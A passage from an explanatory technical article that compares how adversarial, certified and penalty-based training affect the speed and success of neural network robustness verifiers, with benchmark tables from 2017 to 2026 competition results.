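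|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 5.47 s | 0.05% | 95.13% | 94.33% |
| | Large | 157.01 s | 0% | 96.58% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 7.12 s | 1.02% | 92.05% | 80.68% |
| | Large | 203.84 s | 24.1% | 93.25% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 66.08 s | 1.86% | 49.92% | 45.93% |
| | Large | 365.85 s | 9.6% | 50.61% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 60.67 s | 2.47% | 26.78% | 20.27% |
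| | Large | 421.86 s | 5.4% | 28.69% | 19.8% |

The large networks took 5.5 to 29 times as long to verify as the small ones. In three of the four pairs, the verifier proved robustness for a smaller share of images on the large network, despite its higher accuracy under attack. On MNIST at 0.3, timeouts alone could explain the drop from 80.68% to 59.6%. Xiao and colleagues tested the large networks on only the first 1,000 images because verification was so slow. Small differences between the paired percentages may therefore come from the choice of images.

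A larger network isn't always harder to search. On MNIST at a perturbation bound of 0.1, the mean solve time was 0.27 seconds for the large network and 0.49 seconds for the smaller one. Build time made up almost all of the large network's 157-second total.

Someone who wants a more robust network may increase both its size and its training bound. In EEV's results on CIFAR-10, the extra size slowed verification more than the larger training bound sped it up. At a verification bound of 8/255, mean solve time was 0.0025 seconds for the small network with a training bound of 2/255, but 0.0090 seconds for the large one with a training bound of 8/255. At a verification bound of 2/255, the times were 0.0013 and 0.0087 seconds.

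On MNIST, a large network trained with a bound of 0.3 had a shorter solve time than a small network trained with a bound of 0.1 when the verification bound was 0.3, but not when it was 0.1. At 0.1, the large network took 0.0010 seconds to solve and the small one took 0.0004. At 0.3, the large network took 0.0039 seconds and the small one took 0.0713, because the small network had become much harder to search. But the large network also took longer to encode, so its total time at 0.3 was still higher, at 0.118 seconds compared with 0.088. The share of images proved robust was also higher for the large network, at 78% compared with 25%.

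The large networks in this comparison also had the threshold penalty, which the small ones didn't need. Without it, the increase in size would have slowed verification far more.

### When the alternative is training designed for verification

PGD training doesn't reward a network for being easy to verify, whereas certified training, the stability penalty and the threshold penalty all do.

The following table compares each approach with an adversarially trained network of the same design. The first row compares total time, and the others compare solve time.

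| Change in training | Dataset and verification bound | Speed-up | Accuracy lost on unperturbed images (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified instead of adversarial (Tjeng and colleagues) | MNIST, 0.1 | 39 times | 0.9 |
| Stability penalty added (Xiao and colleagues) | MNIST, 0.1 | 13 times | 0.3 |
| Stability penalty added (Xiao and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.6 times | 3.5 |
| Stability penalty added (Xiao and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3.7 times | 10.2 |
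| Threshold penalty added (Jia and Rinard) | MNIST, 0.3 | about 490,000 times | 2.6 |
| Threshold penalty added (Jia and Rinard) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 23,000 times | 18.7 |

Every change made verification faster, but the speed-ups aren't directly comparable because the baselines differ greatly in difficulty. Some baseline runs also timed out, so the full times for the slowest images are unknown. The threshold penalty shows the largest speed-ups partly because EEV could barely verify the MNIST network without it.

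Accuracy fell slightly on MNIST and much more on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At that bound, the stability penalty also lowered accuracy under PGD attack but let the verifier prove more images robust, so which network is better depends on whether the user needs proofs or only resistance to known attacks.

Later methods try to make neurons stable with smaller trade-offs. Liu and colleagues' consistency training reduces the number of unstable neurons and tightens their limits. It sped up verification by up to 450% in tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. *Training for Verification* also increases neuron stability so that verifiers can handle larger problems.

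Another option is to change a network after training. Baninajjar and colleagues solve linear programs to make the network sparser, but the result depends on the original network, and solving these programs may take too much computation for large networks.

A competition benchmark called ReluSplitter shows that robustness and ease of verification can come apart completely. It turns stable neurons into unstable ones while keeping the network's outputs the same. For example, a neuron whose input z always lies between 2 and 3 simply outputs z. The same value can be written as

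2.5 + ReLU(z − 2.5) − ReLU(2.5 − z)

Both of these ReLUs are unstable because z can be above or below 2.5. Rewriting a network this way doesn't change its accuracy, robustness or input sensitivity, but it gives the verifier more cases to check.

In Kaulen and colleagues' 2025 results, α,β-CROWN settled 171 of the 220 ReluSplitter instances, the verifier PyRAT settled 77, and nnenum settled 24. Some of these instances come from the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and nnenum settled all 186 instances in the standard benchmark for those networks. But the ReluSplitter benchmark also includes image classifiers, so the extra unstable neurons may not account for the whole difference between nnenum's two results.

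### What verifiers could settle in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have improved greatly since the experiments of 2017 to 2020. The standard collision-avoidance problems originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three verifiers solved all 186, with a time limit of about two minutes per problem. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on α,β-CROWN's combination of fast bounds and branching.

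Other researchers can now reproduce that approach quickly. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to build the verifier vibecheck in two months, and it took second place in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, its methods include bound propagation, optimised ReLU relaxations and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a graphics processor.

Adversarially trained networks can still be hard for these tools, but so can networks with certified training. These are α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks from 2025:

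| Benchmark | Training | Property proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | PGD, plus a small certified term in one of two networks | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | Certified | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | Apparently certified | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Object detector | Adversarial with ℓ1 regularisation | 61 | 0 | 11 |
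| Sentence classifiers | PGD | 433 | 647 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN settled a smaller share of the vision transformer instances than of any other benchmark that year. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others. These calculations involve more kinds of nonlinear function than a ReLU network, which makes the limits harder to compute. The networks' difficulty may therefore come from their design as well as their training.

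The CIFAR-100 networks were nearly as hard to verify as the vision transformers, with 64.5% of instances settled compared with 62.5%. But they have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, more than 30 times as many as the vision transformers. Certified training may be why a verifier could prove anything about networks that large, although the competition included no adversarially trained network of the same design for comparison.

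The sentence classifiers show that PGD training doesn't make a network hard to verify if the network is small enough. They have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and α,β-CROWN settled every instance within 20 seconds.

How each benchmark's organisers chose its instances also affects the comparison. For the CIFAR-100 networks, they removed images that a fast relaxation could prove robust. Certified training aims to increase the number of such images, so this filter hides much of its benefit. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 attempts. This explains why α,β-CROWN found no counterexamples there, and the results therefore leave out the images on which an attack would have ended verification early.

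In 2026, the competition added a benchmark called "challenging certified training", with six networks and 60 instances that have an average time limit of six minutes each. The name suggests that certified training no longer guarantees an easy proof. That would fit with recent training methods, which gain accuracy by allowing looser limits. At a training bound of 2/255, for example, SABR was more accurate than training on full intervals in Mao and colleagues' measurements, but its limits were much looser, so the verifier has more branching to do.
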